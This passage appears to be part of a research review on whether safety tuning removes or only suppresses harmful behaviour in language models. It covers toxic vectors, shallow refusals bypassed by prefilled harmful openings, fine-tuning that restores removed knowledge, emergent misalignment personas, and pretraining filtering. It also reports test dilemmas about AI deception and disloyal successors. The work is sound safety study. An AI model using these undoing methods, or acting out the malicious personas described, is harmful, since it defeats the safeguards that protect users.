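where x is the list of numbers that represents the text so far. Each kᵢ and vᵢ is a fixed list of numbers stored in the weights, and there are 4,096 such pairs per layer. The function σ gives a value close to zero unless its input is positive. In effect, kᵢ is a trigger and vᵢ is what the layer adds when the trigger fires, which makes some tokens more likely and others less so.

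To find the pairs that promote toxic words, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations. They selected the 128 vectors vᵢ most similar to the classifier's direction. One of these promotes swear words, and another promotes words such as "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

Next they tuned the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On 1,199 openings chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic vectors hardly changed. Instead, small adjustments across many earlier parts of the model added up to a shift in x that kept it away from the triggers. For example, if x · k falls from 2 to −0.1 for one pair of k and v, then with GPT-2's version of σ the multiplier on v falls from 1.95 to −0.05, even though k and v are unchanged.

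When the researchers made seven of the toxic triggers ten times stronger, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its original level. They had added no new toxic text, so the model must have kept its ability to produce such text. The need for a tenfold increase suggests that the tuned model was not close to returning to its earlier behaviour.

The unchanged vectors are weaker evidence than they seem, because tuning hardly changed any part of the model, toxic or not. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because the KL penalty discourages large departures from the starting model, but they did not test tuning without it. They also studied only one fault in one small model, which still wrote a good deal of toxic text after tuning.

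### The first few words of a refusal

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful requests. The tuned Llama began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test how much of its safety came from those opening words, the researchers started the base models' replies with them and let the models continue.

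| Harmful replies | No opening supplied | Opening with "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 68.6% | 2.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B, base | 85.4% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 7B, tuned | 2.1% | 0% |

When their responses began with five words of apology, the base models were about as safe as the tuned ones. After pre-training, they already rarely went on to help once they had begun a refusal, so tuning could make them safe just by making them likely to start with one.

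To check whether tuning had worked this way, Qi and colleagues took a set of harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between the base and tuned models at each token. It was much higher at the first few tokens than later on, where the tuned model's predictions were close to the base model's. As more of the harmful answer was already in place, the rate at which tuned models went on to write something harmful rose from near zero to over 50%. The researchers call this "shallow" safety alignment, because a deeply aligned model would recover even after a bad start.

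They offer a plausible explanation. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the beginning, since nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer and then declines. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored only on text it writes. Once it reliably refuses at the start, it almost never writes the middle of a harmful answer, so training can rarely penalise it there.

Later work shows that this shallowness depends partly on the training method. When Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that start with harmful text and then turn into refusals, the difference from the base model extended further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a larger effect from training in stages. Across three models, the total reduction in the likelihood of unsafe text was about three times that of standard DPO, and average suppression between the 20th and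 100th tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0. This makes a relapse partway through a reply less likely, but the figures measure only how unlikely the unsafe text is, so they don't show that the model has lost the ability to write it.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that tuned models continue to detect harm internally even while they are writing harmful text. Partway through replies, the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and examined the model's activations there. Harmful and harmless replies became easier to tell apart the longer they went on. Activations at the ordinary words of the reply gave a much weaker signal. So these models still detect harm at points in a reply where they no longer refuse, and developers could build on that detection.

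### Does a tuned model spring back?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that tuning is fragile because it uses so little data compared with pre-training. The paper treats a language model as a way of compressing text. If the model gives a token probability p, an encoder can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Adding up the bits for every token gives the pre-training loss in different units, so training a model to predict text is the same as training it to compress text.

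A model has limited capacity, so it can't compress all its training data perfectly. Suppose it has learned from a million pre-training documents and 1,000 tuning documents. Saving one bit on each pre-training document saves a million bits in total, while saving 100 bits on each tuning document saves only 100,000. If the model has to lose some of what it learned, losing what it learned in tuning therefore worsens its total compression least.

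Ji and colleagues turn this into a theorem about what happens when a small third set of documents is added. The model's fit to both older sets gets worse, and the rates are related by

(rate for tuning data) ≈ k × (rate for pre-training data)

where k is the size of the pre-training data divided by the size of the tuning data, and ≈ means "up to a constant factor". In the example, k is 1,000. They compare the two sets to springs joined end to end: when someone pulls on them, the weaker spring stretches more. They call the tendency to return to pre-trained behaviour "elasticity".

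A serious weakness of the theorem is that it treats the model as if it had learned from all three sets together, with each counting in proportion to its size. In real training, developers use the sets in order, and the most recent text has far more influence than its share. If influence were proportional to size, 1,000 tuning documents among a million would barely affect a model's replies, but tuning clearly does affect them. The researchers name a different assumption, about how probability is spread over possible texts, as the theory's main limitation.

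Their experiments are more informative, though they also allow other explanations. In one, they saved three copies of a model at successive points in supervised fine-tuning, then trained later copies on the replies of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the replies of later ones. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's replies gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The later copy had also already learned from everything that shaped the earlier one, so the earlier copy's replies may have been more familiar to it.

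In another experiment, the researchers tuned models to write positive film reviews and then trained them on negative ones. Models that had seen a larger number of positive reviews started out more positive, but their positivity fell faster and ended up lower. Safe and unsafe replies showed the same pattern. The fall was steeper at first in larger models and in models with more pre-training, and then it levelled off. The researchers interpret the levelling off as the model settling near its pre-trained behaviour. But training on negative reviews should make any model more negative, whether or not it tends to return to its pre-trained behaviour. Training on unrelated, neutral text would have been a cleaner test.

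Further training can weaken a model's safety tuning, sometimes even when the new material is harmless. It is still unclear whether the model is returning to its pre-trained behaviour or just losing what it had learned most recently.

### Traits that form early

If tuning suppresses traits from pre-training, researchers should be able to find those traits in the base model and show that they still work in the tuned one. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, did this with OLMo 3 7B, whose developers released copies from throughout its training. They studied four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

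For each trait, they had a copy of the model continue descriptions of a character called Alex, who had either the trait or its opposite. They averaged the model's activations over each group of continuations and subtracted one average from the other. They call the resulting direction inside the model a persona vector. Adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes should bring out more of the trait.

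The researchers could extract working vectors after only 0.22% of pre-training. Earlier copies of the model wrote too poorly to be tested, so the traits may have formed even sooner. The early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to their final versions (1 would mean the same direction), but adding them to the fully tuned model still made its replies show more of the trait.

Supervised fine-tuning made the model harder to push towards impoliteness but not towards the other traits. Evil and sycophancy became harder to bring out only after DPO. This is surprising because, in tests by Latif and colleagues, DPO slightly increased the share of harmful requests that OLMo 3 answered. A model can apparently become harder to push into malice while becoming slightly more likely to help with a dangerous request, perhaps because excessive helpfulness, without any malice, is enough.

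Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthens or weakens these traits but never erases them. Their results support the persona selection model, in which tuning selects a character that pre-training has already made available. However, the researchers supplied the vector themselves, so the experiment shows that the tuned model still responds to it but does not show that the model would ever activate it on its own.

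A second model, Apertus 8B, was an exception. Vectors for evil taken from before the 13-trillion-token point in its pre-training had almost no effect on the tuned version, although early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still worked. Tuning may have changed the evil trait more thoroughly, or the direction for it may have shifted late in pre-training.

### One bad habit that spreads

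The most striking evidence that tuned models retain unwanted characters comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model in one narrow bad habit makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when GPT-4o began giving malicious answers after training on the insecure code mentioned earlier. The rate depended heavily on the questions. They found misalignment in 20% of answers to eight selected questions, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

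Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that the habit need not involve code, since training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance also worked. One model trained on incorrect car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Nothing in the car advice explains that suggestion, so the model must have drawn on something it had learned earlier.

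To find out what that was, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a small number of active features. They trained it on activations from some of GPT-4o's pre-training text, and compared the features before and after the bad training. The feature with the most control over the effect, which they called the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other important features were related to sarcasm.

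Their explanation, which is much like that of the persona selection model, is that training on bad advice strengthens a malicious or sarcastic character, along with the rest of that character's behaviour. Another character, such as a "bad boy persona", even appeared in the written-out reasoning of some of their models.

The bad training affected a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests just as much, so it did not simply undo the safety tuning. Before the bad training, that version answered almost any request but was not generally malicious. The bad training therefore brought out a malicious character that the model did not ordinarily show, even without safety training to hold it back.

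The effect is also easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar number of examples of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%. But the model was still more likely to write insecure code after the health advice than after the secure code. Because some of the original behaviour remained when the broadly misaligned answers had almost disappeared, the repair itself looks like suppression.

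In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found many stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the character comes from pre-training, though the features may respond to such stories without having formed because of them.

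A more direct test would be to change the stories in the pre-training text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closest to comparing tuned models with one that never learned the behaviour. The researchers gave the same kinds of narrow bad training to four models that had learned from different pre-training text, including one whose text had been filtered. All four became misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. The study was mainly about text that discusses AI, so the filtered model had probably still read plenty about human villains. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a behaviour that appears quickly must come from one identifiable kind of text.

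### Testing an attempt at removal

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracted a small set of directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one in a tuned Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Blocking these directions throughout the narrow bad training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without any bad training, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

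Nadaf then tried to edit the directions out of the weights and measured how strong a push was needed to bring the misalignment back. If the edit had removed the behaviour, a stronger push should have been needed, but the required strength was exactly the same as before. When Nadaf extracted the directions again from the edited model, about 97% of the result lay in the space that the edit was supposed to have cleared. This is a good example for future tests to follow, because a developer who reported only the edited model's ordinary replies could easily have claimed success.

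The study covers one model, and it can't show whether the directions date from pre-training, because Nadaf extracted them after tuning. It also didn't reproduce a well-known part of the original finding, that insecure code has much less effect when the training examples present it as educational. Nadaf's models gave misaligned answers slightly more often after training on the educational version (4.5% to 8.0%) than after training on the ordinary one (1.8% to 5.2%).

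### How far the evidence reaches

Ulurmak and Kurban, whose survey covers 373 studies, warn against generalising from results like these. They accept that the evidence is compatible with shallow tuning in particular models, but do not think it shows that tuning affects only style or leaves reasoning untouched in every model. They also say that finding a component that controls refusals does not show that safety as a whole is a filter attached to the end of the model.

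They are right about the range of models. Apart from OpenAI's, the models whose internals these researchers examined in detail had at most 14 billion weights, and tuning methods have changed since Llama 2. Some evidence also points to deeper changes. In the coin-toss test, for example, tuning changed how Claude continued a user's message, not just how it wrote the assistant's replies.

Still, a few good examples are enough to show that tuning sometimes leaves a behaviour in place, and the experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-4o provide them. Showing that tuning has removed a behaviour from a particular model requires evidence about that model, and none of these studies found a clear case of removal. The closest is Apertus, where the early evil vectors were nearly useless. It is safer to assume that a behaviour has only been suppressed until the developer shows otherwise.

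### When suppression is enough

Suppressing the behaviour is enough for many purposes. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers controls the weights, can check replies with a separate classifier and can retrain the model when something goes wrong. If the worst outcome is an occasional insult, it is enough to make insults rare. Suppression is less adequate if the company lets customers train their own versions, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, someone could deliberately supply incorrect but innocent-looking training data to make a model misaligned.

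Suppression is least adequate for a model whose weights are public. Anyone can change the model, leave out the classifier and try to bring back the unwanted behaviour in private as often as they like, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that public release also helps researchers find and fix weaknesses, but they warn that easy ways to reverse tuning would favour attackers.

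Complete removal would also make a model less useful. A model that could not represent insults would be no use for moderating a forum, and one that could not represent malice would write poor villains. In one of Nadaf's experiments, preventing training from changing the relevant part of the weights reduced misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9%, but a score for portraying a capable wrongdoer on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50.

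For insults and malice, then, developers should often prefer suppression to removal. Detailed weapon instructions are different because they are dangerous whoever obtains them, and few users would miss them. If the model's weights will be public, keeping such instructions out of the pre-training text may be a more robust safeguard than teaching the model not to repeat them. However, *Beyond Safe Data* cautions that a model can sometimes work out harmful answers from harmless facts.

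## Experiments that change the pre-training text: could better data replace tuning?

Removing weapon instructions from the pre-training text makes a model safer only if the model cannot learn the same thing from the remaining text. Researchers test this by training models that differ only in their pre-training text and comparing what they can do.

Changing the pre-training text is the strongest available test of whether the text causes a behaviour. Researchers may find the same stereotype in a text collection and in a model trained on it, but the model's size, settings and tuning also affect its answers. If two models have the same design, settings and amount of text but are trained on different text, any difference between them comes from the text or from chance.

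Chance is hard to rule out because pre-training is expensive. Each run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. Researchers therefore often train each version only once, so they cannot measure how much two runs on the same text would differ. Removing documents also shrinks the training text, and researchers usually replace what they removed by repeating some of the remaining documents.

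Filtering amounts to a small change in the pre-training loss:

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 1 for a token that the model should learn to predict and 0 for one that it should not. A document filter sets m to 0 for every token in a document, while a token filter can do so for a single phrase. Labelling keeps m at 1 throughout but puts a marker before each passage, so the model learns one set of probabilities for passages marked good and another for passages marked bad. Developers can also leave the existing text alone and add documents that show the behaviour they want.

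### Early experiments with filters and labels

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, filtered 366 GB of web text at the AI company Cohere. They wrote short statements typical of racist and nationalist rhetoric and appended each one to the opening of every document. A language model computed how probable the statement was after that opening. A high probability suggests that the document expresses similar views, so the researchers removed the documents with the highest probabilities. Together with a word list, this method removed 3.7% of the collection.

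Eleven colleagues read a sample to check the scores. They judged 9.43% of the documents marked for removal to be harmful, compared with 0.66% of those marked to keep. The filter was clearly detecting some harmful text, but it also marked nearly nine harmless documents for every harmful one. If the same rates apply to the 3.7% of documents that the researchers finally removed, about two-thirds of the harmful documents stayed in the training data.

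Models with 355 million weights wrote less toxic text after training on the filtered collection. Training an existing model further on the filtered text also reduced toxicity, so retraining from scratch was not essential. The model trained on unfiltered text did best on two standard tests of predicting ordinary English. Ngo and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the tests contain hateful language, but their check does not support the idea. When they removed test items containing listed words, a smaller model trained on unfiltered text still beat its filtered counterpart at guessing the last word of a passage, by 48.9% to 46.2%.

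Korbak and colleagues tested labelling. A classifier scored every sentence in 3.3 billion tokens of text for toxicity, and a marker before each sentence indicated whether the score was good or bad. They started the trained model's output with the good marker to get inoffensive text.

Suppose 1,000 training sentences follow similar openings, and 300 of them are insults. An ordinary model learns to write an insult 30% of the time. If the classifier wrongly marks 10% of the insults as good and 1% of the polite sentences as bad, the good group has 693 polite sentences and 30 insults. A model asked for good text would then write an insult about 4% of the time, and so would a model trained only on the good group. The advantage of labelling is that the model also learns grammar, facts and what an insult looks like from the other 277 sentences.

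In the experiments, labelling reduced undesirable text up to tenfold and gave a better balance of low toxicity and general ability than filtering did. It also worked better than ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning on labelled text. However, the classifier that labelled the training text also scored the results, so text it wrongly rated as acceptable would have counted as a success. The fine-tuned models learned from the same kind of labels, so the result does not show that labelling beats the preference training developers use today. The models were also tiny, with 124 million weights.

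### Removing dangerous knowledge

More recent filtering experiments have targeted particular subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models that knew little about the biology relevant to weapons, which they measured with questions on related but fairly harmless science. They used a language model to list key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. The strictest filter removed every document containing two or more of these terms, 8.4% of the main collection. A milder version passed some of these documents to a classifier and kept those it classed as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

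The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The public test of this knowledge was easy to game, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they also used a version in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models scored at about the level of guessing on that version. They showed no visible loss on general tests outside biology.

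O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Most studies of tuned models lack such a test. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards added after pre-training. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards but did not improve the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. By this measure, filtering comes much closer than tuning to removing the knowledge.

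A filtered model could still answer the questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, so filtering gives little protection when the model can search the web. The researchers note that someone with access to such a search tool could also use it without the model.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. If a page about growing vegetables contains one sentence about food poisoning, a token filter can hide only that sentence, while a document filter has to keep or discard the whole page. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

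The largest models trained with medical tokens hidden predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. For document filtering, the equivalent was about 1/30 of the computing. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one of their answers to a question from the public stated that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Their scores fell slightly in biology, the subject closest to medicine that the researchers wanted to keep.

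Results on durability are less reassuring for protein models, which learn to predict hidden parts of a protein's sequence much as language models predict words. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, compared models trained with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly changed their performance on others. The effect was larger in bigger models, although much of it came from one family of viruses, the retroviruses.

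Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. It took at most 1.4 billion tokens, under 0.5% of the pre-training amount, and cost no more than about $80 even for the largest model, with 3 billion weights. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models.

This result is closer to that of O'Brien and colleagues than it first appears. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that retraining one of those language models would also cost less than $100, so filtering was ten times as durable as the alternatives but still cheap to undo. The bigger obstacle may be finding suitable text to train on. Protein sequences are mostly public, but O'Brien and colleagues note that the documents and test questions they used cost their makers over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect.

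Anthropic has also tried filtering. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pre-training data. This reduced the model's margin above random guessing by 33% on a test of harmful capabilities. For example, on a four-choice test, where guessing scores 25%, accuracy would fall from 55% to 45%.

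### When removal makes tuning harder

Removing toxic text is less straightforward. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering out toxic documents made a model write less toxic text but also made it worse at recognising toxicity. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes the reverse experiment, in which researchers trained models with 1 billion weights on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Because the amount of clean text stayed the same, any harm could not be due to having less of it. Rathi and Radford summarise this and similar studies as showing that models exposed to less toxicity in training produce less of it, but are also harder to tune to respond well to toxic requests.

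Maini and colleagues found something similar with dangerous requests. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different versions of the same web text, then tuned them all on conversations that included refusals. Right after tuning, nearly all the models refused nearly all dangerous requests. The researchers then trained them further on school mathematics problems, which often weakens safety tuning, and tested them again.

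| Pre-training text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| The same, plus harmful documents rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same, plus conversations with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

These figures measure how well the tuning survived. Training on only the safest documents made it slightly less durable, while each addition made it more durable. The five-point increase is small, given that each version may have been run only once. The filter was also extreme. It kept only documents that scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, which removed many that were only mildly sensitive.

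Sam and colleagues used the same materials to study timing, and their results suggest that removing harmful documents may also discard facts that rewriting them would preserve. The model trained only on safe documents answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for a model also trained on rewritten harmful documents from the start. Their average scores over seven tests were much closer, at 36.1% and 37.2%.

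O'Brien and colleagues suggest why removal worked in biology but not here. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't easily reconstruct it. Rudeness and willingness to help with a harmful request are general tendencies that don't depend on rare facts, so a model can pick them up from the remaining text. The model may also need to understand these tendencies before tuning can teach it to avoid them.

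Rathi and Radford support this with an experiment in which they trained models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. After token removal, a model refused new medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. They suggest that the filtered model's task was easy because it only needed to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, filtered models had trouble telling texts on neurology from texts on infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. Insults are harder to detect this way because they usually consist of words that also appear in the harmless sentences the model was trained on.

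But the filtering method also mattered. A model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, although it too had learned from much less medical text. None of these studies removed both toxic text and scientific knowledge from otherwise identical models, which would test the explanation more directly.

Knowledge can also be harder to remove than the explanation implies. *Beyond Safe Data* describes a world of invented drugs and their effects. A statement such as "drug B leads to heart failure" counts as safe because patients need to know about side effects, but naming a drug for someone who wants to cause heart failure counts as harmful. The researchers removed every statement that went from a dangerous effect to a drug, trained a small model on the rest, and tuned it to refuse harmful requests.

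The model could still work backwards from warnings to answer harmful requests. It answered 30.6% of them when the researchers supplied the first word of its reply, and 43.2% after further training on harmless examples. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. A real drug reference book poses the same problem, because its safety warnings can also inform a reader who means harm. The experiment exaggerates the problem, though, because almost all the facts in the experiment's world can be reversed in this way.

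### Adding good examples

If removing bad text can make tuning less effective, adding good text may be more worthwhile. *Alignment Pretraining* compared the two approaches by testing how models expect an AI system to behave. With help from Claude Opus 4.5, the researchers wrote roughly 4,200 questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can make the new system follow its developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the old system's values.

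They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they used word lists to filter out most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines. For the other two, they added artificial documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well. These documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote none for the remaining questions, to test whether the effect would carry over to them.

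| Misaligned choices by base models | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than filtering, and the effect carried over to questions without matching documents. Each question appeared with its answers in both orders, so a model that ignored their content would score 50%. The ordinary model's 45% is close to that, which gives little reason to think that stories about rogue machines had made it hostile. Adding bad examples changed the score only slightly, to about 50%. The fall to 31% after filtering is better evidence that existing discussion of AI affects these answers.

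The researchers then gave all four models the same tuning. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on ordinary text made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on bad examples ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, which fits the idea that tuning works better on behaviour a model has already learned to represent.

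But the comparison put tuning at a disadvantage, because the safety examples used for tuning dealt mainly with toxic language and dangerous requests from users, while the test questions were about deception, self-preservation and the pursuit of power. A fairer comparison would add the same examples of good AI behavior to the tuning data of a model pre-trained on ordinary text. The test also measures only which of two written options a model prefers. A model trained on thousands of stories in which AI systems choose well may have learned how such stories end without becoming more trustworthy on long tasks.

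Average performance on seven general tests fell by at most four percentage points. Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could try the method without retraining a model from scratch.

### Comments from an intended persona

Under the persona selection model, tuning selects among characters learned in pre-training, so one approach is to add the right character to the pre-training text. Minder and colleagues did this by inserting short first-person comments into about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token collection. They chose every document that a classifier had rated harmful and a similar amount of harmless text. Another language model wrote a comment at a random point in each document, judging the preceding text against a written set of values. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added only 0.55% to the total token count.

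Each comment followed a special marker, which was later also placed at the start of the assistant's replies. The model therefore learned to predict the original document, including any abusive text, as well as what a character with the intended values would think of that document.

To test whether timing matters, the researchers trained one model with 3 billion weights on comments throughout pre-training and another on the same comments only in the final stage. Both models learned to predict the same tokens. The researchers also trained a model with no comments and one with the harmful documents filtered out, and gave all the models the same tuning.

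After tuning, the models trained with early or late comments were both better than the models without comments at resisting attempts to trick them into answering harmful requests, and late comments worked better than early ones. Early comments worked clearly better in moral dilemmas, such as whether an AI system should report faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug. The model with early comments did 19 percentage points better at avoiding risky choices than the one with late comments, which did no better than the ordinary model. In a smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, the advantage of early comments was only about 4 points.

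Late insertion worked well in *Alignment Pretraining*, so the two studies' results on timing seem to conflict. One possible reason is that the documents in *Alignment Pretraining* described AI systems in situations much like those in the test. The comments in Minder and colleagues' study never dealt with the dilemmas, so the models had to apply general values to new cases, which may take longer to learn. Two model sizes are too few to establish that the advantage of early comments will keep growing with model size.

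Some of the evidence also comes from tests that favour the method. Minder and colleagues wrote their own test of whether a model follows the set of values, and it covers the same values as the comments. The dilemmas are more convincing because they came from other researchers. But their score depends on the probability that a model gives to each of two options, and a model could give the better option a higher probability without acting on it.

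The benefits of the comments also depended on the tuning data. Minder and colleagues tuned their models on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant's replies expressed the same character through the same kind of first-person comment. The benefits shrank when they used the original replies to the same requests instead. The model had learned the intended character from the comments, but tuning still had to connect that character to the assistant. The method in *Beyond Safe Data*, which inserts verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe" into the text, also relies on tuning examples that contain the same verdicts.

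### Why these models still need tuning

Changing the pre-training text can make a base model much safer. Maini and colleagues reduced harmful completions by their base model from 44% to 11% by training it on rewritten documents, refusals, moral lessons and warning tags. But a safer base model still just continues documents, so it may answer a question with a list of more questions. Every study here that produced an assistant used tuning to do so. Many of the others tested only base models, using multiple-choice questions or measuring how well the models predicted text.

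The improved text also relied on other models that had already been tuned. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the harmful documents for Maini and colleagues, a group of models including GPT-5 Mini wrote the stories for *Alignment Pretraining*, and a Qwen model wrote the comments for Minder and colleagues. Researchers used tuned models because they can follow detailed instructions about what to write. Much of the improvement in the data therefore comes from the judgement of tuned models, which a new model learns earlier, during pre-training.

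Tuning is also easier to revise. If a company changes its mind about what its assistant should refuse, it can tune the model again within days. Changing the pre-training text means repeating the most expensive stage of training. At the $4 per chip-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, one run in *Alignment Pretraining* would cost about $80,000, for a model far smaller than commercial ones.

Better tuning may reproduce some of what safer pre-training achieves. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, had an ordinary model write replies to safety-related prompts, then trained its token probabilities to match those of Maini and colleagues' safer model on the same replies. Later training on mathematics raised the share of harmful requests it answered by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for a model with ordinary safety tuning. It also scored an average of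 48.2% on general tests, while the safer model scored 27.4%. The ordinary model had learned from far more text, however, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of safe text on general ability. The tuned model also learned its more durable safety from a model whose developers had changed its pre-training.

The fourth step of the argument for tuning, that developers cannot remove all harmful content before pre-training without loss, is therefore too broad. Developers can remove most of the dangerous knowledge in a narrow field with little measurable loss elsewhere, and this filtering protects a public model better than tuning alone. The step is better supported for abuse and for willingness to help with harm, where removing the text can leave a model less able to recognise what it should avoid. None of these experiments tried to remove skewed portrayals of groups or contradictory claims.

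## Released products: what got through, what was wrongly blocked, and whose standards applied

Researchers choose the prompts in a laboratory test, but a released product has to respond to whatever its users type. A news report about a chatbot's hateful or false reply shows that the failure can happen, and may also show why if the developer explains what it had changed. It can't show how often, because nobody counts the ordinary replies. A service that writes 100 million replies a day and gets one in ten million badly wrong would still give reporters ten examples a day. To estimate a rate, researchers need an audit, in which they fix the questions in advance and count all the answers.

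### Three failures with different causes

In December 2020, the South Korean company Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The company had built the chatbot from private messages that people had submitted to its dating-advice app, and withdrew it about three weeks later, after it gave hateful replies about lesbians, Black people and disabled people. The training text is the most direct explanation for these replies. South Korea's privacy regulator found that the service picked its replies from about 100 million sentences written by young women, so the chatbot was largely repeating things people had said to each other. Alignment tuning might have made such replies rarer, but InstructGPT did not come out until about a year later. The messages did not come from the open web, so avoiding web text does not guarantee clean training data.

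In November 2022, Meta released a public demonstration of Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, textbooks and reference works. Meta withdrew it three days later, after users showed that it wrote confident articles with invented facts and references. Abusive web text cannot explain these inventions, which fit better with the proof by Kalai and colleagues that a model will make errors even if all its training text is true. A lack of tuning may also have contributed, since Galactica had no preference training that could have taught it to admit ignorance. But OpenAI's ChatGPT, released two weeks later, was tuned and still invented references.

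Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had also been tuned when it posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler in July 2025. xAI blamed a change to the instructions its software gave the model before each reply, and said the underlying model was not at fault. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, also attribute the posts to changed instructions, including one to be more "politically incorrect".

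The instructions explain the timing of the posts. But an instruction to be politically incorrect is not an instruction to praise Hitler, so that content must have come from the model's training or from the users' posts it was answering. Tuning also had not stopped the model from following a bad instruction. InstructGPT had the same weakness when prompted to produce toxic text.

### Refusals to criticise repressive governments

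People share fewer screenshots of wrongful refusals than of harmful outputs, because refusals are dull. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is an audit that counted such refusals. The Associated Press covered it in July 2026 in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*. The Board is a panel of experts that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. A Meta-funded trust pays for the Board, and one of the models the Board tested was Meta's.

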